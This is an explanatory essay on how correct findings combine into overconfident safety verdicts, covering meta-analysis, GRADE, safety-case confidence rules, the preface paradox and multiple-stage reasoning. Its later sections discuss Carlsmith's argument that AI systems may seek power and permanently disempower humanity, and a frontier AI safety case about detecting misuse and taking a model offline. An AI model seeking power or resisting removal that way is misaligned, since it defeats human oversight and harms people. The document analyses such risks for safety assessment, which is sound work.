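# How individually sound findings combine into an overconfident safety verdict

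## From separate findings to one safety verdict

A safety verdict is the judgment that a system, drug or activity is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators make one when they license a medicine, and companies make one when they decide to release an AI model. Assessors almost always base the verdict on more than one study, combining trials, tests, inspections and calculations that were often done by different people for different purposes. Even if each result is correct, the assessors can be more confident in the verdict than the combined results justify.

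Take an invented case. A hospital is deciding whether to buy a new infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The purchasing committee has four reports:

- Engineers ran the pump 2,000 times on a bench with salt water, and it delivered within 5% of the set dose every time.
- Programmers reviewed version 3.1 of the code that calculates the dose and found no fault that could cause an overdose.
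- Technicians blocked the line 300 times, and the alarm sounded every time.
- Nurses used the pump for a month on 400 adults on one ward, and no patient came to harm.

The committee writes, "The pump is safe for use in this hospital." None of the four reports contains a mistake, but the committee's sentence covers conditions that the reports don't. The trial included only adults, and the hospital has a children's ward, where doses are much smaller. Some drugs are thicker than the salt water used in testing. The manufacturer now ships version 3.2, which is not the version that was tested. Nobody checked what happens when the battery runs low, or when a tired nurse types 50 instead of 5.

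A finding is the result of one study, test or analysis, stated with the conditions under which the investigators obtained it. For example, "the alarm sounded in 300 of 300 simulated blockages on a bench" is a finding, but "the alarm works" is not, because it leaves out the conditions. A finding's scope is the system, population, conditions, outcome and period to which it applies. A verdict also has a scope, and the committee's verdict has a wider scope than its four findings combined. Medical reviewers try to define scope before they look at results. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) tells them to frame each question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome.

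Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the terms this way in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and stress that the number is a judgment, not a measurement. Confidence is easy to mistake for a failure rate. The claim "The pump fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses" already contains a probability, which describes how the pump behaves. The assessor's confidence in that claim is a second probability, which depends on the test data, the assumptions and the reasoning. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that engineers had long neglected this second kind of uncertainty. British nuclear regulation called for failure rates as low as reasonably practicable; a study group that included two of these three researchers recommended that assessors should also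 be as confident as reasonably practicable that the stated rate was true.

A verdict is overconfident when someone holds it with more confidence than the evidence as a whole supports. A true verdict can therefore be overconfident. Suppose the evidence on the pump supports 80% confidence and the committee declares itself 99% sure. If the pump then runs for ten years without hurting anyone, the verdict was true but still overconfident. An assessor who issues many verdicts at 95% confidence, when the evidence warrants exactly that, should expect about one in twenty to be false without any of them being overconfident. So whether an accident happens doesn't settle whether the verdict was overconfident. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of misused numbers. Engineers had serious worries about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while management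 relied on quantitative risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Such estimates would have been no better founded for the earlier shuttle flights, all of which returned safely.

### Pooling studies

The most mechanical way to combine findings is meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of the medical-review organisation Cochrane, describe two stages. First the analyst expresses every study's result in the same measure, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate). Then the analyst takes a weighted average. In a very common version, inverse-variance weighting, the weight of each study is one over the square of its standard error:

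$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum Y_i / SE_i^2}{\sum 1 / SE_i^2}$$

$Y_i$ is the estimate from study $i$, and $SE_i$ is its standard error. These weights minimize the random error of the pooled estimate.

Say two hospitals compare the new pump with the old one. Hospital A finds 4 fewer dosing errors per 1,000 infusions, with a standard error of 2. Hospital B, with more patients, finds 2 fewer, with a standard error of 1. The weights are 1/4 and 1, so the pooled estimate is (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 1.25 = 2.4 fewer errors. Its standard error is one over the square root of the summed weights, about 0.9, smaller than either hospital's. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.2 fewer errors.

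That calculation uses the "fixed-effect" assumption that the true benefit is the same at both hospitals. A random-effects analysis instead lets the true benefit vary between hospitals around an average. If the variance of those true benefits is 2, each weight becomes 1/(squared standard error + 2), which gives 1/6 and 1/3. The pooled estimate rises to 2.7, but the interval now runs from just below zero to 5.4, so it no longer rules out an average benefit of zero. The data are the same in both analyses, and two studies are far too few to establish how much the true benefit varies.

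Neither calculation corrects a fault in the studies themselves. If nurses at both hospitals under-report errors on the new pump by 2 per 1,000, the pooled estimate is also off by 2 per 1,000, and its interval is no wider. Deeks and colleagues put the heading "Do not start here!" at the top of their chapter for roughly this reason. They warn that pooling can mislead badly when reviewers have not first worked on the question, the selection of studies and the risk of bias.

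### Grading a body of evidence

A systematic review takes that earlier work into account. The reviewers define a question, search for relevant studies, select them by stated criteria, judge each for bias, and pool the results if that makes sense. Then they rate the evidence as a whole. Over 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for this last step.

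Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out how it works. The rating has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from non-randomized studies usually starts at low, because the people who got the treatment may have differed from the others to begin with. Reviewers then consider five reasons to rate down:

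- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how investigators designed or ran the studies
- inconsistency, meaning results that differ for no known reason
- indirectness, meaning studies of somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- imprecision
- publication bias, meaning a literature that lacks studies with unwelcome results

Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for each problem, and can lower it by two for a very severe one. They can also raise the rating, for instance when a non-randomized study finds a very large effect that no obvious bias explains.

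A GRADE rating applies to one outcome, not to a treatment as a whole. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues on compression stockings for long flights, there is high certainty that stockings prevent symptomless clots in the deep veins, but the certainty is moderate for clots in surface veins and low for swelling. There is no estimate of the effect on deaths because none of the 2,821 participants died.

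The rating also depends on how much the reviewers want to claim. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, treat certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. In their example, a meta-analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If reviewers claim only that the drugs prevent some deaths, they have no reason to rate down for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero deaths prevented. If they use the same trials to claim that the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval crosses the threshold and the certainty drops.

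### Safety cases

Engineers often have evidence that can't be averaged, such as test logs, code reviews, mathematical proofs and records of design decisions. They combine it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, healthcare providers and regulators of high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks for AI models. Feakins and colleagues are critical of the AI versions so far. In their view, AI developers mostly argue after a model is built that testing found nothing bad, whereas the older industries build the argument from the start of development and maintain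 it until they retire the system.

A safety case has a top-level claim, such as "the pump is safe for adult wards in this hospital". Evidence supports this claim through subclaims, sometimes through further subclaims below those. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a small example in which the parent claim is that a test process is sound. Its subclaims are that the test oracle (the means of judging whether a test came out right) is sound, that the procedure is sound, and that the software under test is the software people will actually use. These three subclaims establish the parent claim only if there is no fourth way for the testing to go wrong, an extra requirement called a side condition or side-claim.

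When an argument goes hazard by hazard, the side-claim is that the analysts have identified all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that a side-claim is logically just another subclaim, so the parent claim depends on it as much as on the others. But a side-claim is easier to forget. The hospital committee never wrote one down, so it never asked whether dose accuracy, software, alarms and a month on a ward were everything that mattered.

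Bloomfield and Rushby also split the use of evidence into two steps, which I think of no less use outside engineering.

The argument starts with a measured result, that the alarm sounded in 300 of 300 simulated blockages, and moves to a more useful claim, that the alarm will warn staff when a line blocks. That move needs its own support, such as reasons to believe that a clamp on a bench behaves like a kinked tube under a patient's arm and that a nurse down the corridor can hear the alarm. Engineers have several methods for working out how much confidence the evidence gives the top-level claim, and they disagree about which to use.

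### How far one finding should move an assessor

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Forensic experts often report DNA matches this way, according to *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*. For a partial DNA profile shared by one person in 100, a match is practically certain if the suspect left the trace and has a probability of 1 in 100 if an unrelated person did, so the ratio is about 100.

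Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the committee is initially 80% confident that the dose code has no overdose fault, which is odds of 4 to 1. A review team would pass sound code 95% of the time and miss a real fault 19% of the time. If the team finds no fault, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.19 = 5, so the odds rise to 20 to 1 and the committee's confidence rises to about 95%.

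Most of that 95% was there before the review, so high confidence after a finding doesn't show that the finding was strong evidence. Some findings shouldn't change confidence at all. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test oracle that engineers had checked extensively, but only against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle's good record is no evidence that it is sound for the changed requirements, because the record was equally likely whether or not it is (a likelihood ratio of 1). The review of version 3.1 of the pump's code has the same weakness if the manufacturer rewrote the dose calculation for version 3.2.

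Now a second team reviews the same code, with the same error rates, and also finds nothing. May the committee multiply by 5 again, reach 100 to 1, and call itself 99% confident? Only if the two findings are conditionally independent given the claim. That means that once it is settled whether the code has a fault, the first team's result makes no difference to the probability of the second team's:

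$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, C) = P(E_2 \mid C) \quad \text{and} \quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } C) = P(E_2 \mid \text{not } C)$$

Both equations have to hold. Plain independence is a different condition, and good tests normally violate it because their results all depend on whether the system is safe. With the numbers above, a clean first review raises the probability of a clean second one from about 80% to 91%, even when the teams' errors are unrelated.

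Often the two findings are dependent, meaning that learning one is wrong changes the probability that the other is wrong. The usual reason is a shared cause of error, a single fault that can make several findings wrong together, such as a mistake in the specification that both teams worked from. The committee then needs the likelihood ratio of the second finding given the first. If the second team uses the same checklist and would miss exactly the faults that the first team missed, that ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 20 to 1. Multiplying by 5 anyway would be double counting, which means giving the same information weight more than once. If the second team would miss 60% of the faults that got past the first, and would still pass sound code 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and confidence ends up near 97%.

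Bloomfield and Rushby use the same mathematics to recommend seeking further evidence that would be surprising, given the evidence already collected, unless the claim were true. After a long run of successful tests, another success would not be surprising, but a clean result from static analysis, which examines the code without running it, might be.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, start from about the smallest safety case possible, which argues that a system is safe because hazards A and B are gone. This argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion depends on every claim being true. If hazard B remains, even excellent evidence that hazard A is gone doesn't show that the system is safe.

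A disjunctive argument is one whose conclusion holds if any one of several claims is true. Suppose the pump has a dose limit in its software and a mechanical valve that shuts when the drug flows too fast. A runaway flow can't reach the patient if either works. An argument for a single claim can also be disjunctive, as when engineers support "the code is correct" with both a mathematical proof and a test campaign. The proof and the tests are each a line of evidence (engineers also say "argument leg"), a body of evidence with its own assumptions that supports the claim by itself.

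If an assessor has 90% confidence in each of two claims, a conclusion that needs both can have at most 90%, and a conclusion that needs only one has at least 90%, however the claims depend on each other. Yet the two arguments can look the same on a diagram, with two boxes under a third. One method described in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) therefore requires the user to specify, for every step with several subclaims, whether they combine as a conjunction, a disjunction or a hybrid of the two.

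Three of the committee's four reports cover accurate dosing, sound code and a working alarm. The pump needs all three, so a good result on one doesn't make up for a failure of another. The fourth report, on the ward trial, bears on the safety of the pump as a whole, but only for adults on one ward for a month.

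## Arguments in which every claim must be true

A patient on an infusion pump can be harmed if the software calculates the wrong dose, the alarm stays silent when a line blocks, or the battery dies. Any one of these failures is enough, so calling the pump safe means claiming that the dose is right, the alarm sounds, and the battery lasts. This follows from De Morgan's law, which states that the negation of "A or B or C" is "not A, and not B, and not C". A safety verdict is therefore usually conjunctive, even if nobody set out to write a conjunctive argument, and each additional route to harm adds another claim that must be true.

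Even with backup barriers, every claim in the safety argument must be true. The pump's dose limit and mechanical valve together support one claim, that a runaway flow can't reach the patient, but the argument still depends on every other claim on the list.

Safety cases for AI also require every claim to be true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides a safety case for a coding agent into two pathways to harm, one through the company's product code and one outside it. A good result on the product code does not rule out harm through the other pathway. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a method in which a complex claim that has been divided into parts holds only if all the parts hold.

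Confidence that every claim is true can differ from confidence in the verdict. The verdict is at least as probable as all the claims being true if together they are enough to make the pump safe, and at most that probable if safety needs every one of them. The two probabilities are equal only when the committee has listed exactly the claims that matter. A faulty alarm harms nobody if no line ever blocks, and this possibility raises confidence in safety above the calculated figure. A route to harm that nobody listed lowers it below that figure.

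### The product rule and the sum of doubts

For "A and B" to be true, A has to be true, and B has to be true in the cases where A is. In symbols:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

If A and B are independent, learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, so the last term is just P(B). Repeating the step for n independent claims gives the product rule:

$$P(\text{all true}) = P(C_1) \times P(C_2) \times \dots \times P(C_n)$$

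If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Most people would call each claim well supported, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false.

Independence is a strong assumption, and there is a rule that does without it. Picture 100 equally likely ways the world might be, given everything the assessor knows. A claim held at 95% confidence is false in five of them. Ten such claims can spoil at most 50 of the 100, and they spoil fewer if some of the same worlds make several claims false together. At least 50 worlds therefore remain in which all ten claims are true. Writing $d_i$ for the doubt about claim $i$:

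$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n)$$

Under the sum-of-doubts rule, which mathematicians call a Fréchet bound, the probability that every claim is true is at least one minus the sum of the doubts about the individual claims. If the doubts add up to more than one, this lower bound is zero.

The whole list also can't be more probable than its weakest claim. Ten claims at 95% can therefore reach at most 95% together, and only if all ten are false in exactly the same cases. How the claims depend on each other determines where the overall probability falls between 50% and 95%. An assessor who reasons "95% on every point, so 95% overall" has assumed, probably without noticing, that the ten claims are either all true or all false.

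| Number of claims | Confidence in each | Product | Sum-of-doubts floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0% |

When the total doubt is small, the two rules nearly agree, because they differ only over cases where two or more claims fail together, and those are rare. With ten claims at 99%, an assessor who knows nothing about dependence can still be at least 90% confident that all ten are true. The rules also give the confidence each claim needs to reach a target for the whole argument. For 95% confidence in a ten-claim argument, the total doubt can be at most 5%, or half a percent per claim if divided equally, so each claim needs about 99.5%.

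### A cyber-misuse safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a piece of a safety case about an AI model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The piece supports the claim that, if the model makes a new type of attack possible, it will take at most seven days to detect the attack and take the model offline. It has three subclaims:

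- Detection: monitoring picks up every novel attack within one day.
- Revision: staff update the safety case within five days of a detection.
- Removal: the developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top-level claim becoming false.

The argument has seven components: the evidence for each of the three subclaims, three side-claims about that evidence, and a side-claim covering the step from the subclaims to the seven-day limit. If confidence is equal across the components, reaching 95% for the seven-day claim requires 99.29% in each when the doubts are added, or 99.27% when the confidences are multiplied. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to justify 99.3% for any of the seven, given how poorly anyone understands frontier AI systems. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of a much larger case, and for serious harms, 95% confidence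 in the top-level claim may not be enough.

Barrett and colleagues also applied both rules to lower numbers, which they made up for illustration. Combining each subclaim's evidence with its side-claim gave 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal. The product of the three is about 22%, or 17% with the remaining side-claim at 80%. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives zero. The response plan could still succeed, but the three numbers alone don't guarantee any chance of that, because they allow for at least one of the three steps going wrong in every possible world.

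Barrett and colleagues had reservations about the 22% because the product rule assumes independence, and these subclaims probably aren't independent. The same team and budget might serve all three, and a quick revision leaves more time for removal. (They list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts as well, which is a slip, since that bound holds however the claims depend on each other.)

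Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 that the product is exact for this example. The revision claim is about what happens after monitoring has detected an attack, and the removal claim is about what happens after staff have found that the safety case no longer holds. The 81% is therefore already conditional on detection, and the 56% is conditional on both detection and revision. The first formula above uses these conditional probabilities, so multiplying them does not require independence.

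They seem right about the formula, but their reading makes the result depend entirely on the estimates. To give the 81% honestly, an assessor has to imagine that detection has succeeded, consider what that would reveal about the team, and only then judge revision. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence in three claims is 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to 61%. If the truth of the first claim raises the second to 89%, and the truth of both raises the third to 95%, confidence in all three rises to 76%.

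Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules for safety cases but no longer recommend either for general use. The calculated confidence is always very low at the top of the argument and hardly depends on what the argument is. They now choose among several rules according to how the subclaims support the parent claim, and keep the product rule for chains like detection, revision and removal.

### The preface paradox

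Philosophers have argued about the same problem since the 1960s, with a book in place of a safety case. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described an author who thanks colleagues for their help and adds that the remaining errors are the author's own. The paradox has four premises:

1. The author has good reason to believe each statement in the book.
2. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author has good reason to believe that this one contains a mistake too.
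3. If the book contains a mistake, its statements aren't all true. The author's beliefs, including the one in the preface, therefore can't all be true together, and the author can see this.
4. Nobody can rationally hold beliefs that they know to be incompatible.

By the first three premises the author is a sensible person who has learned from experience. By the fourth the author is irrational.

Makinson tentatively answered that "rational" can describe a single belief or a whole set of beliefs. The example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the admission in the preface, but it doesn't show that the set is. He conceded the awkward consequence that the author has to change some beliefs to have a rational set, and his answer gives no way to tell which ones.

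Another reply is to reject the rule that anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may also believe "A and B". The rule fails if belief just means high confidence. Suppose the book has 300 independent statements, and the author is 99% sure of each. By the product rule, there is about a 5% chance that all of them are true. The author can therefore consistently be 99% sure of each statement and about 95% sure that there is an error somewhere. The drawback of this reply is that an argument whose every step is acceptable can still reach an unacceptable conclusion, which most people assume is impossible.

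A committee can become overconfident in a safety verdict by accepting every finding above 95% confidence and then accepting whatever those findings jointly imply. This rule fails because each finding can pass the threshold while the probability that all of them are true falls below it.

Some philosophers prefer to say that the author believes only that the book as a whole is close to the truth, which it can be despite a few errors. This is convincing for a history of Rome but less so for a safety case, where the one false claim may be about the way someone gets harmed.

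### How people judge compound events

This matters because people tend to misjudge such probabilities. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people choices between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on an event made up of a series of simple events. The choices fitted the hypothesis that people's estimates for the compound event stay too close to the probabilities of the simple events. People overestimated the chance that everything in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one thing would.

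In a safety assessment, both errors make the assessor overconfident. Suppose a system has eight independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time. All eight work at once only 43% of the time, so an assessor whose estimate stays near the 90% figure will be much too high. Each safeguard also has a 10% chance of failing, and an assessor who stays near that figure will greatly underestimate the chance that at least one fails, which is 57%.

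*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that people still overestimate the probability of two events occurring together after learning more about each event. In the experiment, 29 students watched samples of marbles from five boxes to learn what share in each box was solid and what share striped. They then estimated the probability of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box and a particular kind from another, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates were too high by 0.18 on average. After a second round of sampling, the students judged the single boxes more accurately and were better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but they still overestimated the pairs by 0.17.

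Nilsson and colleagues think that most of the students averaged the probabilities when they should have multiplied them. With probabilities of 50% and 80%, the right answer is 40%, but no average of the two can be lower than 50%. In a second experiment, memory aids for the single probabilities reduced the overestimate. The size of the error may not carry over from students judging marbles to professional safety assessors judging test reports. The result suggests that a committee could improve each of its findings and remain just as overconfident about the combination, and that writing down the component figures before judging the whole is worth the small effort.

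### When multiplying gives too low a number

The product rule can also mislead in the other direction. Barrett and colleagues point out that adding any uncertain claim to a case lowers its score, so thorough cases tend to score worse than careless ones.

Suppose a committee's argument that the pump is safe rests on three independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is 86%. A second committee, assessing the same pump, adds two more independent claims at 95%, one about the battery and one about typing errors, and gets 77%. The first committee's argument also depended on the battery and the nurses' typing, but by leaving them out, it treated both as certain. If both committees know the same things, 77% is the better figure and 86% is overconfident.

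Splitting a claim that is already on the list should not change the overall confidence in it. If the committee is 95% sure that the code is sound and someone divides the code into ten modules, the ten new figures should still multiply to 95%, which requires about 99.5% for each module. An assessor who gives every module 95% out of habit ends up at about 60%, and the extra doubt comes only from how the claim was divided. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method allowed assessors to raise the calculated figure by hand to give credit for smaller and better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective and make the result harder to reproduce.

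Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the general pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

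Yudkowsky identifies three errors that tend to occur together. Forecasters estimate each stage's probability as things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook routes to the outcome that skip some stages. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who wants a small answer can get one by listing more stages. He adds that knowing about the first error isn't enough to avoid it, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens.

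An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of being strong. A strong candidate passes each of six stages with 95% probability, and a weak one passes each with 30%. Each stage considered alone then has about a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives about 1.5%. The true chance of passing all six is 22%, almost entirely because the candidate may be strong. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so after four successes the right probability for the fifth stage is about 94%, even though a forecaster who gave that figure at the outset would have looked absurdly overconfident.

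Multiplying is still correct when the probabilities are conditional, so "fallacy" is a harsh name for the method itself. Yudkowsky had also cited, as an egregious case, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that his figures were conditional, and that he had deliberately left out alternative paths because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgement Project recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time. One failed forecast about Trump is not enough to show how often the method misleads people.

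### Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's objection

Both kinds of error come up in a dispute about AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the supposition that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them (65%).
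2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

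The product is about 5%. This time the argument is for danger, so the consequences of error are reversed. Such an argument will worry people too much if they overestimate conjunctions, but the 5% is falsely reassuring if multiplying has pushed the number too low.

Carlsmith warned that people judging a later premise may fail to imagine having learned that the earlier ones are true, that the estimate may depend on how many premises the argument has, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For that last reason, he called his 5% estimate a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two. His three-premise version also gave 5%, but the agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, his estimate had risen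 above 10%.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put the probability of catastrophe at 77% or more, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, and he thought the structure of the argument partly explained the gap. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate falls between them. This is suggestive at most, because many honest estimates would also fall in that range, and Carlsmith's six figures run from 40% to 95%, so he didn't simply write "about half" for each step.

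Soares's own numbers are better evidence. He gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version, he chose figures off the cuff and got 69%. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, though his views about AI had not changed and he had the fallacy in mind as he wrote. An effect of that size is worth correcting, but it is far too small to explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about the premises, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and whether governments would react to early disasters.

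Carlsmith partly conceded on the fifth premise. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising it to reflect a closer link between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power altogether. Raising that premise's probability alone from 40% to 80% would double the product to about 10%.

He replied that long arguments aren't suspect in general. Some really are conjunctive, he said, like the prediction that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, but others only look that way because of how someone has divided them up. He thought a good formulation makes a factor common to several steps a premise of its own. He also thought that AI arriving, the safety problem being hard, and humanity failing to solve it were separate enough that three premises was close to the minimum.

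Carlsmith had restated his argument positively, as a case that humanity will be fine, but Soares thought this didn't help. The positive version is disjunctive, because humanity is fine if any one of the six premises is false, so "reasonable" uncertainty about each premise raises the probability of survival to 63 in 64. Soares suggested also writing a conjunctive argument for survival and seeing whether the two arguments can be reconciled. For illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

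Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but denied that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. A research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem, so the chance of survival could be higher than 22.5%. His own 5% was only a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe. Even if those conditions guaranteed survival, a reader who accepted both sets of numbers would have accounted for only 27.5% of the probability, with the rest in futures that neither list describes.

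## Doubt about the argument itself

Carlsmith considered adding a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate, to allow for catastrophes that happen even though one of his premises is false. That correction is smaller than the estimate itself, but when experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, the same kind of correction can be a thousand times larger than the calculated risk.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report which concludes that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The experts who wrote it may have used a wrong theory, left something out of their model or made an arithmetic error. Their figure is therefore the probability of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need the overall probability, which also accounts for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

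Harm can come about in two ways, with a sound argument or with an unsound one. Adding the two probabilities, and expanding each with the rule for "A and B" from the previous section, gives:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound}) \times P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound}) \times P(\text{unsound})$$

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Calling the catastrophe impossible would only set the first term to zero, leaving the total at one in a million.

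Doubt about an argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk. If a report puts a risk at 40%, a flaw could as easily mean the true figure is lower. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The correction also matters much less for larger risks. With the same two one-in-a-thousand doubts, a reported risk of 10% stays at almost exactly 10%.

### How often arguments are unsound

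Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and each has failed in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

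Error rates are harder to find than examples of errors. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One model-based estimate is that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues base their estimate of calculation errors on hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. They guess that risk analysts do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and estimate about one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. These numbers are rough, and a safety report that outside experts have checked may be much more reliable than an average paper. But its chance of being flawed would have to be about a million times lower than one in a thousand to be as small as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

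### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk at no more than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

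That analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. An error wouldn't necessarily mean a disaster, but the stated bound would remain roughly right only if the probability of disaster given an error were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers would see much the same thing in a universe where most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and bounded the risk at one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. The episode is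 good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but not that harm is likely when they do.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised a similar worry about black holes. Its main safety analysis used several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed, and concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists who wrote the analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small as the overall risk.

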